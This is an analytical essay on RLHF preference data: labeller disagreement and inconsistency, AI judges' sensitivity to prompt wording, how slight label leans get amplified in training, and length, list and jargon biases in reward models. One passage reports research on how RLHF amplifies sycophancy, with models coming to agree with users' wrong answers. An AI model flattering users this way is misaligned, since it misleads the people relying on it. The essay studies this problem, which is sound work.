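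Precise drafting can't remove the need for interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the common legal observation that "every application of a text to particular circumstances entails interpretation". Courts limit a judge's freedom to interpret through precedents, rules about which law overrides which, and agreed methods of reading a statute, while a labeller has only the guide and perhaps a chat channel.

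Narrower questions, such as the yes-or-no checks OpenAI adopted for InstructGPT, reduce the gap between instructions and labellers' choices. Coyne cites a DeepMind project that likewise asked annotators whether an answer broke particular rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice".

Buyl and colleagues examined labellers' discretion in two sets of human preference labels, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They found that labellers had wide discretion and often used it arbitrarily, going against the principles instead of weighing them. This criticism seems harsh for HH-RLHF, since Anthropic had let its labellers use their own idea of harm.

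Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, measured how often labellers agree when the instructions leave almost everything to their judgement. They had 33 computer science students relabel 720 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. After an hour of training, the students judged the "quality" of each answer, a word the researchers deliberately left undefined. Two students labelled each pair, choosing A, B or neither. They made the same choice 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. The 59% isn't directly comparable with InstructGPT's 73%, because a third option gives people another way to disagree.

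The pairs explained little of the disagreement. Each student also scored the same answers one at a time, from 1 to 5, and the students mostly disagreed about different pairs in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the preference implied by each student's separate scores matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time. A preference label therefore depends partly on how the question is asked.

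Labellers can disagree even when they are experts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports on mental-health experts who rated chatbot answers. Their intraclass correlation for how well an answer kept boundaries was 0.087, which means roughly that differences between the answers accounted for 9% of the variation in the ratings. Most of the rest came from the raters and from error. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The study notes that averaging the scores would not solve this, because the average may match no expert's judgement.

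*Who and What?* (2026), a study of people who labelled texts under the same guidelines, found that much of the variation in their labels seems to come from how particular individuals react to particular items. Balancing a workforce by age or politics would therefore probably not be enough to even out these differences. Where the instructions leave a gap, the labeller's own values are likely to decide the label, and the company will find it hard to predict which way.

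### Labellers who disagree with themselves

A label might not express any lasting value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, one person gave the exchange "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version of much the same request. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

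Survey researchers have known for sixty years that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, and that they often form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A label based on an opinion formed this way carries some information about the labeller's values, but a label given with no opinion carries none. One person rated a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

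The finding that drew most attention concerns what happens to majority judgements in PluriHarms without the inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's ratings

A value near 1 means that a person's ratings for privacy, for example, are as scattered as their ratings overall. The researchers split the raters at the median of this measure. They repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, counting any rating above 50 as a yes. Compared with votes drawn from all raters, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did.

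The paper's main finding is that filtering out high-inconsistency raters flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. That figure may combine both comparisons, since the two counts add up to 28, which is 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If so, removing the inconsistent half flipped the verdict for only about 11% of prompts.

The filter also changed whose values counted. The consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so dropping the others made the verdicts stricter. The stricter verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate, because prompts within a theme differ in how dangerous they are. Someone who carefully rates a mild privacy question 20 and a stalking request 95 will look more inconsistent on this measure than someone who rates both 90. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They also found that demographic, political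 and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company couldn't use these traits to screen for it when hiring.

All of this concerns human ratings of single prompts and answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is often easier, at least when one is clearly better.

### Review and rule-breaking

In principle, review brings labels closer to the instructions, because a second person checks the work against them. But where the instructions are vague, the reviewer's interpretation replaces the labeller's.

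Some reviewers must first check whether a person did the work. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained documents on projects for OpenAI that can include more than ten thousand contractors. The rules forbid contractors from using AI, so reviewers look for repeated words, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work. Reviewers are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which one document calls unreliable, or to tell contractors what raised suspicion.

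One contractor said people were dismissed for using AI "all the time". Another, who had used it, shared what they presented as their termination letter, which mentioned the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. These are a few anonymous accounts, and they don't show how many labels are affected. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) offers a rough comparison from paid online surveys, where AI-assisted responses ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk, though survey respondents have less to lose than a contractor with a steady income.

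When a labeller pastes two answers into a chatbot and copies its choice, the dataset gains an AI-generated label marked as human. That label reflects the chatbot's leanings and a prompt that nobody recorded. Most of the clues reviewers use to spot AI output, such as repeated words and dashes, are little help because they don't appear in a bare choice of A or B.

Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer, to sabotage the training. They doubted that this made much difference, because they were one of hundreds of raters.

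The arithmetic mostly supports that doubt. Suppose honest labellers prefer answer A 70% of the time, and one labeller in ten chooses at random. A's share falls to 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%. If that labeller instead always reverses the honest choice, it falls to 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 0.85 to 0.75 in the first case and 0.66 in the second, so A still scores higher in both. The damage is worse if the saboteur labels most of the pairs on one subject, because there are few honest labels to offset theirs.

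### How an AI judge applies a principle

Some companies would like models to do the rating instead of people. Slashdot quotes a WIRED report that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, seemed to be using its human raters to train a system to rate answers automatically. A system trained that way starts from the raters' habits, whereas the original constitutional AI method starts from a written principle.

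For each comparison, the judge model receives the conversation, one principle phrased as a question (for example, which answer is less harmful) and the two answers as options (A) and (B). The label comes from the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token. If these are 0.8 and 0.2, the reward model trains on a label that is 80% in favour of A. Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness.

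Each time, the principle is drawn at random from the list. In a passage that Buyl and colleagues quote, Anthropic says the model "does not look at every principle every time", but that each one comes up many times during training. There is no rule for which principle wins when two conflict, so the make-up of the list in effect decides.

In the rent control example, the list might have two relevant principles, one favouring the more balanced answer and the other the more direct one. The judge might give A, which covers both sides, a probability of 0.9 under the first principle and 0.2 under the second. Over many draws, the average label for A is then 0.55, close to a tie. Adding a third principle that restates the first in other words raises the average to about 0.67, so the list favours balance more strongly even though it contains no new idea.

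AI judges also have leanings of their own. Buyl and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed significantly from human labellers in how they prioritised principles. These models are now old, but any judge's training can affect how it applies the principles. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that models agreed moderately with people about which answer was better, but poorly about how much better. Earlier research had found that AI judges can favour an answer because of its position or length. Subasic and colleagues found that changes such as adding a written reasoning step to the judge's prompt reduced both biases.

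### Consistent errors

When Subasic and colleagues gave AI judges identical instructions and turned the randomness in their output almost off, the judges gave the same score about 90% of the time (kappa 0.89), making them more consistent than the freelancers. But when the researchers reworded the instructions, as they had for people, average kappa fell to 0.40 in their main results, though they report 0.24 elsewhere. In some cases the new wording reversed which of two models scored higher.

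The judges did worse on vaguer criteria. Kappa averaged 0.69 for whether an answer followed from the evidence supplied, and 0.26 for the overall quality of a dialogue. Some of the drop may reflect real differences in meaning, since people rated the rewordings 76 out of 100 for asking the same thing, but people handled those differences far better. The five judges included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and current models may be less sensitive to rewording. Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.1, but they report how far the two models agreed with each other, which doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 is less sensitive to rewording.

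*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found much the same for labels in business research. Replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference, but restructuring a prompt's clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings.

An AI judge is consistent mainly in repeating its own judgements, and even that depends on the settings. Kappa fell to 0.39 on the same instructions when its output was more random.

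An AI judge that takes "balanced" to mean "has bullet points on each side" will make that error in every pair where it applies, and collecting more labels from it only repeats the error. If a hundred people misread "balanced" in different ways, many of their errors cancel, though the permissive raters in PluriHarms show that not all do. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that models tend to agree with each other more than people do, which they suggest may reflect a shared bias, so a second model is a weaker check than a second person. A consistent error is easier to spot, though, and the developer can reword the prompt and relabel everything without hiring anyone.

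Developers can also put the same question to the judge in several wordings and combine the results. Using all five wordings costs five times as much as using one, but Subasic and colleagues got 86% of the improvement at about twice the cost by combining wordings selectively. Combining wordings removes the effects of a particular wording, but not a leaning that the judge shows under every wording.

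Longer guidelines may not help either. *AIR* (2025), a study that kept prompts and answers fixed while varying how they were labelled, recommends having a model score each answer on its own, rather than using pairwise comparisons or fine-grained guidelines. The recommendation is based on the trained models' benchmark results, not on whether the labels matched anyone's policy. A developer who follows it may get a more capable model, but leaves more of the value judgements to the scoring model.

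## How a slight lean in the labels becomes a strong habit

Training can enlarge consistent leans in the labels. If labellers slightly favour one kind of answer, the finished model may give that kind nearly every time, even if nobody made a mistake. Two worked examples with invented numbers show how.

### Invented example: hedged answers

Suppose labellers compare pairs of answers that are equally good except that one hedges ("this may depend on your circumstances"), and they pick the hedged answer 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the hedged answer's reward is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405.

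Suppose also that the model hedges in 10% of its answers before reinforcement learning, so the odds of hedging are 1 to 9. The formula for the best possible policy multiplies these odds by exp(0.405/β), or 1.5^(1/β).

| β | Odds of hedging multiplied by | Share of answers that hedge after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 14.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 20.0% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 45.8% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 86.5% |
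| 0.04 | about 25,000 | over 99.9% |

The labels are the same in every row, and anyone checking them would find a mild 60–40 split. Only β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, changes. Engineers choose its value, which labellers never see.

Researchers use values as low as the one in the last row. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, set the penalty at 0.04 in experiments on answer length, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, set it at 0.02. But the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. As Lamparth's team points out, multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models that rank every pair identically can therefore produce chatbots with different habits.

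The calculation assumes that the reward model is perfect, giving hedging exactly 0.405 points on every prompt, and that training reaches the best possible policy. It also assumes that hedged answers are otherwise no better or worse, and that before training the model hedges 10% of the time on each prompt. If it instead always hedged on a tenth of prompts and never on the rest, training would change nothing, because under the formula training only shifts probability between answers the model already gives to the same prompt.

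Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a more general rule. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when, among the starting model's own answers, it goes together with a higher value of exp(r/β). For a yes-or-no behaviour and gentle training, this comes to roughly

change in frequency ≈ p(1 − p) × (average reward gap) / β

where p is how often the starting model shows the behaviour. (Shapira and colleagues write β for what is 1/β here.) With p = 0.1, a gap of 0.405 and β = 1, the change is 0.036, so hedging rises from 10% to 13.6%, close to the exact 14.3%. The factor p(1 − p) is nearly zero for anything the model almost never or almost always does. A model that hedges once in 10,000 answers would still hedge in only about 0.6% of them after training at β = 0.1.

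Under stronger training, a behaviour that scores worse on average can still become more common, because a few answers with extremely high scores can dominate the average of exp(r/β).

These results also assume unlimited preference data and exact optimisation, but Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction on real models. They used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had a reward model pick the best of several replies. Picking from more replies led to more agreement with the user's mistake where the reward model scored agreement higher on average, and to less where it scored correction higher.

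Hedging is a convenient example, but current reward models seem to favour blunt answers over hedged ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. All five tended to score a blunt wrong answer above the same wrong answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it by 22.6% on average. These questions have right answers, so the result may not carry over to political or medical advice, where a hedge can be part of a good reply.

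### Invented example: an odd word and no wrong labels

Suppose labellers have instructions to prefer the warmer answer unless the plainer one is more accurate. Each pair contains one warm answer and one plain one, and the warm answer wins 70% of the time. The model that wrote the answers used an odd word, say "lantern", in 8% of the warm answers and 2% of the plain ones. The word isn't in the instructions and doesn't affect the labellers' choices.

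In 10,000 such pairs, exactly one answer contains the word in 968:

| Which answer has the word | Pairs | Pairs won by the answer with the word |
|---|---|---|
| Only the warm one | 784 | 549 |
| Only the plain one | 184 | 55 |
| Total | 968 | 604 |

The answer with the word wins 604 times out of 968, or about 62%. That is a stronger lean than the one towards hedging, although no labeller has any opinion about lanterns. (The figures assume that the word turns up in one answer independently of the other.)

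A reward model that could measure warmth and accuracy perfectly would give the word no points, because a warm answer wins 70% of the time with or without it. But warmth is hard to measure because it is spread across a whole answer, while a single word is easy to detect. A reward model that went by the word alone would give it 0.51 points. A real one would probably give it somewhere between 0 and 0.51, and the only evidence against treating the word as a sign of warmth is the 184 pairs where the plain answer contains it.

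An auditor who reread all 968 pairs would find no wrong labels, because in every pair the labeller either chose the warmer answer or had a good reason not to. Removing mislabelled pairs therefore wouldn't help. Hiring labellers who care more about warmth would strengthen the lean towards the word. If the warm answer won 90% of the time, the answer with the word would win about 75% of the time.

The cause is in the candidate answers, which Movva and colleagues treat as a source of preference data separate from the labels. The developer could rewrite the answers so that the word appears equally often in both kinds, but would have to notice the word first.

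Training with even a perfect reward model would make the word somewhat more common. If the language model gave warm answers half the time before training and always afterwards, the share of its answers containing the word would rise from 5% to 8%. An auditor would need to separate this side effect of warmth from the effect of rewarding the word itself.

In the invented data, the 184 exceptions at least make it possible to distinguish a reward for the word from a reward for warmth. If the word had appeared only in warm answers, the labels in those pairs would fit either reward equally well. Lamparth and colleagues note more generally that many reward functions explain the same preference data, so an irrelevant feature can be impossible to distinguish from a relevant one. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem.

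### Overused words in a real model

OpenAI's goblin case shows that training can spread a verbal tic, and Juzek and Ward (2025) measured something similar in Meta's Llama. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, they gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 the first halves of nearly 10,000 medical abstracts and asked them to continue the text. The tuned version's training included DPO on preference data. The base model used "nuanced" as an adjective 0.6 times per million words, and the tuned model used it 51.4 times, an increase of 8,342%.

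That percentage is less precise than it looks. Each set of continuations ran to a little over two million words, so the base model probably used the word only once, and the tuned model about a hundred times. The increase is real, but one more use by the base model would have roughly halved the percentage.

Juzek and Ward tested whether people favour such words by generating pairs of abstracts on the same topic and of about the same length. One abstract in each pair had many of the words that the tuned model overuses, and the other had few. The researchers asked participants only which abstract they preferred overall. After excluding nearly half the data for poor quality, they had 4,039 choices, and participants had picked the abstract with more of the words in 52.4% of them. They had left out notorious words such as "delve", in case people had already turned against them, so the figure may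 understate the original preference.

A reviewer would be unlikely to notice a lean of 52.4% in a sample of 400 labels, because the standard error is 2.5 percentage points and the result would be hard to distinguish from an even split. Yet this lean corresponds to a reward gap of 0.096, and at β = 0.02 the formula would multiply the odds by about 120. A lean this small could therefore produce an increase as large as the one in "nuanced".

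Whether it did is less certain. The 52.4% preference was for whole abstracts full of such words, so the preference for any single word may be much weaker. Meta also taught the tuned version of Llama to follow instructions, use tools and avoid unsafe content, so preference training isn't the only difference between the two versions. Juzek and Ward consider human feedback the most plausible cause, but they didn't train a model on the choices they collected.

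### The history of length bias

Researchers have studied length more than any other unintended feature. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models and then chatbots on three datasets whose labels came from different sources. WebGPT has human preference labels on long answers to questions. Stack's labels come from upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. RLCD's data was made by prompting a model for a good answer and a bad one and labelling the pair accordingly.

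| Dataset | Longer answer won | Average answer length before and after training (tokens) | Share of the reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human labels) | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack (upvotes) | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD (AI-generated) | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% |

Singhal's team calculated the last column by grouping answers of similar length and measuring how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, almost all of the increase in reward came from longer answers.

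A stronger lean in the labels did not always produce a stronger habit. WebGPT had the weakest lean towards long answers but the largest growth in length. This is partly because answers in the Stack experiment were already close to the length limit, and partly because the WebGPT reward model learned to favour long answers. It gave similar scores to both answers in most pairs. When it was confident, it mostly favoured the longer answer, including in many pairs that it got wrong. Across several answers to the same prompt, its scores correlated with length at 0.72.

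Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. The resulting chatbot beat the model from before reinforcement learning in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD. A chatbot trained on the real reward model won 58% and 63%. AI judges made these comparisons and may have favoured length, so the figures don't show that people would have found the long answers as good.

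The researchers also tripled the penalty for moving away from the starting model, raising it to 0.12. Answers on WebGPT then grew to only 120 tokens instead of 230, as the hedging example would suggest, but the change made almost no difference on the other two datasets.

They also tested whether the imbalance in the labels was the cause, by dropping pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to about zero. The chatbot trained on the balanced labels gave shorter answers than it had before reinforcement learning, and AI judges preferred them to those of the chatbot trained on the original labels. On WebGPT the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing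 one feature, such as length, may leave related features that a reward model can still use, such as the amount of detail.

### Where length bias stands in 2026

Developers have since worked to remove length bias, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues gave reward models school mathematics problems with a concise correct answer, a padded correct answer of about 480 words and an incorrect answer of ordinary length. An older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, picked the correct answer far more often when it was padded. Several newer models picked it less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded right one. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for long answers.

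An auditor therefore can't assume that a current reward model favours longer answers, or that it favours shorter ones. The direction may even depend on the test. One of the newer models that penalised padding in mathematics still tended to score longer answers higher on a general benchmark, perhaps because long answers there often contain more useful content.

Removing one lean can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and made more errors on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused these changes, not the labels or reinforcement learning in general.

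### Intended features and "spoilers"

Studies of length start with a feature that researchers already suspect matters. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) looked more broadly at Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which has human preference labels. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark every conversation for 19 features. Two were target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the data was meant to teach. They called the other 17 "spoiler" features, including eloquence and positive sentiment.

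They then fitted a regression that treats a reward model's score as an effect for the prompt plus a number of points for each feature present. They did this for a reward model trained on three other preference datasets and for a version also trained on HH-RLHF. Training on HH-RLHF raised the value of harmlessness from −0.85 points to 2.09, so the labels had the intended effect. The value of eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81.

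The reward model leaned towards eloquence before it was trained on the HH-RLHF labels, and the lean became weaker during that training. The earlier datasets or the underlying language model could have caused it. Someone who examined only the final reward model might blame the HH-RLHF labels instead.

It is also debatable whether eloquence is unintended here. Anthropic let its labellers decide what "helpful" meant, and some may reasonably have thought that a well-written answer is more helpful. Without a detailed rule, the researchers drew their own line between intended and unintended features.

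A feature's apparent effect in a regression can also come from another feature that isn't on the list, so Revel and colleagues had a model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. If rewriting made a preferred answer sound less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by 13%. Tone therefore had a modest effect of its own.

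Surface features may matter most when two answers differ little in other ways. In 73% of the pairs, GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers. The reward model's scores for the two were also often close, and a small bonus for tone can then change which answer scores higher. GPT-4 Turbo's marks are fallible, however, and the researchers found that some changed when a different model did the marking.

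### Leans that grow in the reward model

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared training labels with the reward models trained on them, measuring how far each leaned towards length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. The labels came from Skywork, a popular collection for training reward models. Skywork combines several datasets, some of which developers built with AI models, so the labels are of mixed origin, although the paper describes them as human preferences.

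In a sample of 2,500 pairs, where one answer had a list and the other didn't, the answer with the list won 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

To measure how each feature alone affected the reward models' scores, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to add the feature while keeping the content the same. The language model then rewrote each result to remove the feature, so that both versions had been rewritten and differed in as little else as possible. The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time.

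Even an accurate reward model could produce the jump from 65.5% to 89.5%. If labellers chose lists 65.5% of the time and the answers were otherwise equal, such a model would score lists 0.64 points higher, and so would rank the list first in every such pair. This is one way a mild lean can become a firm one before reinforcement learning begins. People also mostly agreed with the reward models about lists, with majority votes of three labellers differing from the models' choices in only about 15% of cases.

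The results for jargon and vagueness are harder to defend, because for both, the reward models' choices differed from the majority of labellers' more than half the time. Averaged over all five features, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. So people slightly disliked these features when they could see them in isolation, but the reward models scored responses containing them higher.

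One likely reason is that jargon and expertise tend to appear together in ordinary answers. Labellers may have chosen the expert answer despite its jargon, much as the labellers in the invented example chose warm answers and ignored the odd word. The rewritten pairs separate jargon from expertise, and the reward models' scores on them show that the models had learned to treat jargon as a sign of quality.

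Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on new pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. Preference data can therefore change such a lean, but the original data may not have created it, since the new pairs could equally have reduced a lean that came from somewhere else.

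### The pretrained model as a rival explanation

A reward model usually starts as a language model that has already learned associations from a vast body of text. Some of its leans may come from that text rather than from any label.

Researchers can test this by keeping the preference data fixed and changing the underlying model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) begin *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* with two reward models that a developer had trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

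The pattern held across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of such questions. Models built on Llama gave higher rankings to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma gave higher rankings to words about relationships, such as "friends". The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before fine-tuning.

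Christian's team then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. On 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training and then stayed the same. With a larger dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

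Even more data may not close the gap if the training method protects what the base model knows. Another team's reward models, trained on more than 630,000 pairs with a method designed to preserve the language model's abilities, still showed a large gap. Christian and colleagues note that this comparison wasn't controlled.

This is strong evidence that the same labels can lead to different values, because only the underlying model varied in the controlled runs. However, the tests used one-word answers to abstract questions, and Christian's team measured the reward models' scores but did not train chatbots on them. The tests also focused on words for values, so they don't show where a lean towards long answers or lists comes from.

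Fein and colleagues tested how reward models score stated confidence. Two of the models came from the same developer and training process, but one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and noted which label got the highest score. They then checked whether each model favoured higher confidence on the questions where it had scored the correct answer above the wrong ones. The correlation was 0.18 for the Qwen-based model and 0.35 for the Llama-based one. The underlying model is the most likely reason for the difference, though this was a single pair of models.

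If the reward model and the chatbot are built on the same language model, that model's leans enter the policy formula twice, through π₀, the probabilities before reinforcement learning, and through the reward r. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model would reduce the influence of the reward but preserve more of π₀.

The labels and the pretrained model may also not be independent causes. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that human annotators tend to favour answers that base models are more likely to produce, even when the answers are equally correct. People apparently like familiar phrasing, and base models have learned the same phrasing from people. Even a reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would still have this lean.

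The policy formula shows how far this could go. Suppose part of the reward is α · log π₀(y), where α measures how strongly labellers favour familiar answers. Putting this into the formula gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β)

as far as that part of the reward is concerned. If α equals β, training squares the original probabilities before rescaling them, so an answer that was four times as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. The habit then comes from both the base model and the labels, and neither on its own would look extreme. In practice models don't always become more uniform, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some give answers more varied than the text they are meant to match.

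Comparing reward models built on different language models can reveal an inherited lean only if the language models differ on it. If Llama, Gemma and Qwen all favour bulleted lists because they learned from similar web pages, every reward model built on them may favour lists too, and a developer comparing these reward models could wrongly attribute the preference to the labels.

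## What is recorded about each label and what is lost

Comparing reward models can't settle whether the labels caused a lean, so an auditor has to go back to the labels. A label that records only "A preferred" is little help. The auditor also needs to know who or what made it, when, and under which version of the instructions.

The table shows what a full record might hold for one label on the rent control answers, with invented entries.

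| Field | Entry | What it helps an auditor check |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller | L-0417 (a pseudonym) | Whether a lean comes from a few people |
| Author of the prompt | A different labeller | Whether people reward answers that agree with them |
| Instructions | Version 3.2, with a copy of the text | Whether the choice followed the rules of the day |
| Question | "Which answer is fairer?" | What winning meant |
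| Time | Start and finish | Which batch the label belongs to, and whether the labeller rushed |
| Source of each answer | Model, version and settings | Whether labellers prefer one model's style |
| Order on screen | A first | Whether position affected the choice |
| Choice | A slightly better | Whether it was a close call |
| Reason | "B leaves out the tenants" | Which part of the instructions the labeller had in mind |
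| Review | Reviewer R-12 agreed | Whose judgement the label reflects |
| Later changes | Dates of any filtering, relabelling or merging | Whether the label is still the original one |

Each label's record should include the question the labeller was asked, because the same click can mean opposite things. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes how Anthropic's early crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and then picked the *more* harmful of the two. A developer who wants a harmless model has to reverse all of these choices before training. If the raw clicks were pooled with ordinary preference labels, training would reward harmful answers.

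A less obvious detail to record is who wrote the prompt. Lambert raises a question from the researcher John Schulman about whether the person who writes a prompt should also compare the answers, since that person may favour the answer that agrees with them. A developer can look for this effect only if the record shows who wrote each prompt.

Labels become less useful as the model changes, so it matters which version produced each answer. According to Lambert, preference data works best when the answers come from a recent version of the model in training, and Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. A label from an early stage may compare two answers that the current model would not produce.

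### What public datasets keep

Lambert knows of no open model, as of 2026, whose developer has released all its human preference data along with the methods for collecting it. Researchers have published several human preference datasets, though, and these differ widely in what they keep. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset and compares it with HH-RLHF and PRISM. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes another, which NVIDIA bought from the labelling company Scale AI.

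| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment | HelpSteer2-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 | 7,118 after filtering |
| Labellers | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 | 3–5 for most pairs |
| Labels separated by labeller | No | Yes | Yes | Votes combined into one label for training |
| Strength of preference | No | Score from 1 to 100 for each answer | Choice among four answers | Slightly better, better or much better |
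| Reasons | No | Mostly for whole conversations | For 44% of comparisons | Written with each vote |

HH-RLHF averages nearly 1,500 comparisons per labeller, but the published data doesn't show which comparisons came from the same person. Chalkidis notes that Anthropic favoured the most prolific workers, so a handful of people could account for much of the dataset. An outsider who finds an odd pattern in the data can't tell whether it reflects the preferences of five people or a hundred.

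PRISM comes closest to a full record. The codebook in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) shows that every score is stored with a pseudonymous labeller ID, IDs for the conversation and the turn, and the name of the model that wrote the answer. The labeller ID links to a survey in which that person described their background and values. There is no field for an instruction version, but one is hardly necessary, because the team collected everything within a month and gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. The codebook does include a field for whether the labeller had chosen a conversation on any topic, one about their values or one about something controversial.

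Some things are missing even here. The number attached to each answer within a turn is random and has nothing to do with its place on the screen, so a researcher can't use it to check whether people favoured the answer they saw first. And when two answers shared the top score, one of them won at random. The scores still reveal such ties, but someone who keeps only the winner will see a preference that the labeller never expressed. (The codebook also counts 27,437 winning answers for 27,172 sets of answers, so a few sets seem to have more than one winner.)

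HelpSteer2-Preference keeps the order of the answers, so Wang and colleagues could see that labellers preferred the second answer 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. They suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that labellers may have favoured whichever answer they read last. Tagging each answer with the model that wrote it would help to distinguish these explanations. The preference mixture for OLMo 2, an open model, has such tags, and researchers have used them to trace a behaviour.

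### From the laboratory to the worker and back

Several parties usually handle a label before it is used in training. The vendor knows who its workers are, but the contract determines what it tells the laboratory about them. Lambert adds that the default terms often forbid the buyer to release the data openly. Such a clause keeps records from the public, but the laboratory can still hold them.

The worker then makes a choice, and anything the interface doesn't collect is lost. Even when workers are asked to explain a choice, they can't always do so in their own language. For Community Alignment, labellers in France, Italy, Brazil and India mostly compared answers in their own languages but had to explain their choices in English, so that the vendor could check the quality of explanations from every country. A Hindi speaker's explanation in English may leave out the nuance that decided the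 choice.

Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 labellers who repeatedly failed checks. Some checks were attention tests in which three of the four answers were about something unrelated, such as a recipe or a Mediterranean cruise. In others, reviewers graded the written explanations. Removing people who fail the attention tests doesn't affect which values the labels express, but a grade for an explanation depends partly on what the reviewer finds convincing. If the record doesn't show why a labeller was dropped, nobody can later check whether the reviewers removed careless people or people with unusual views.

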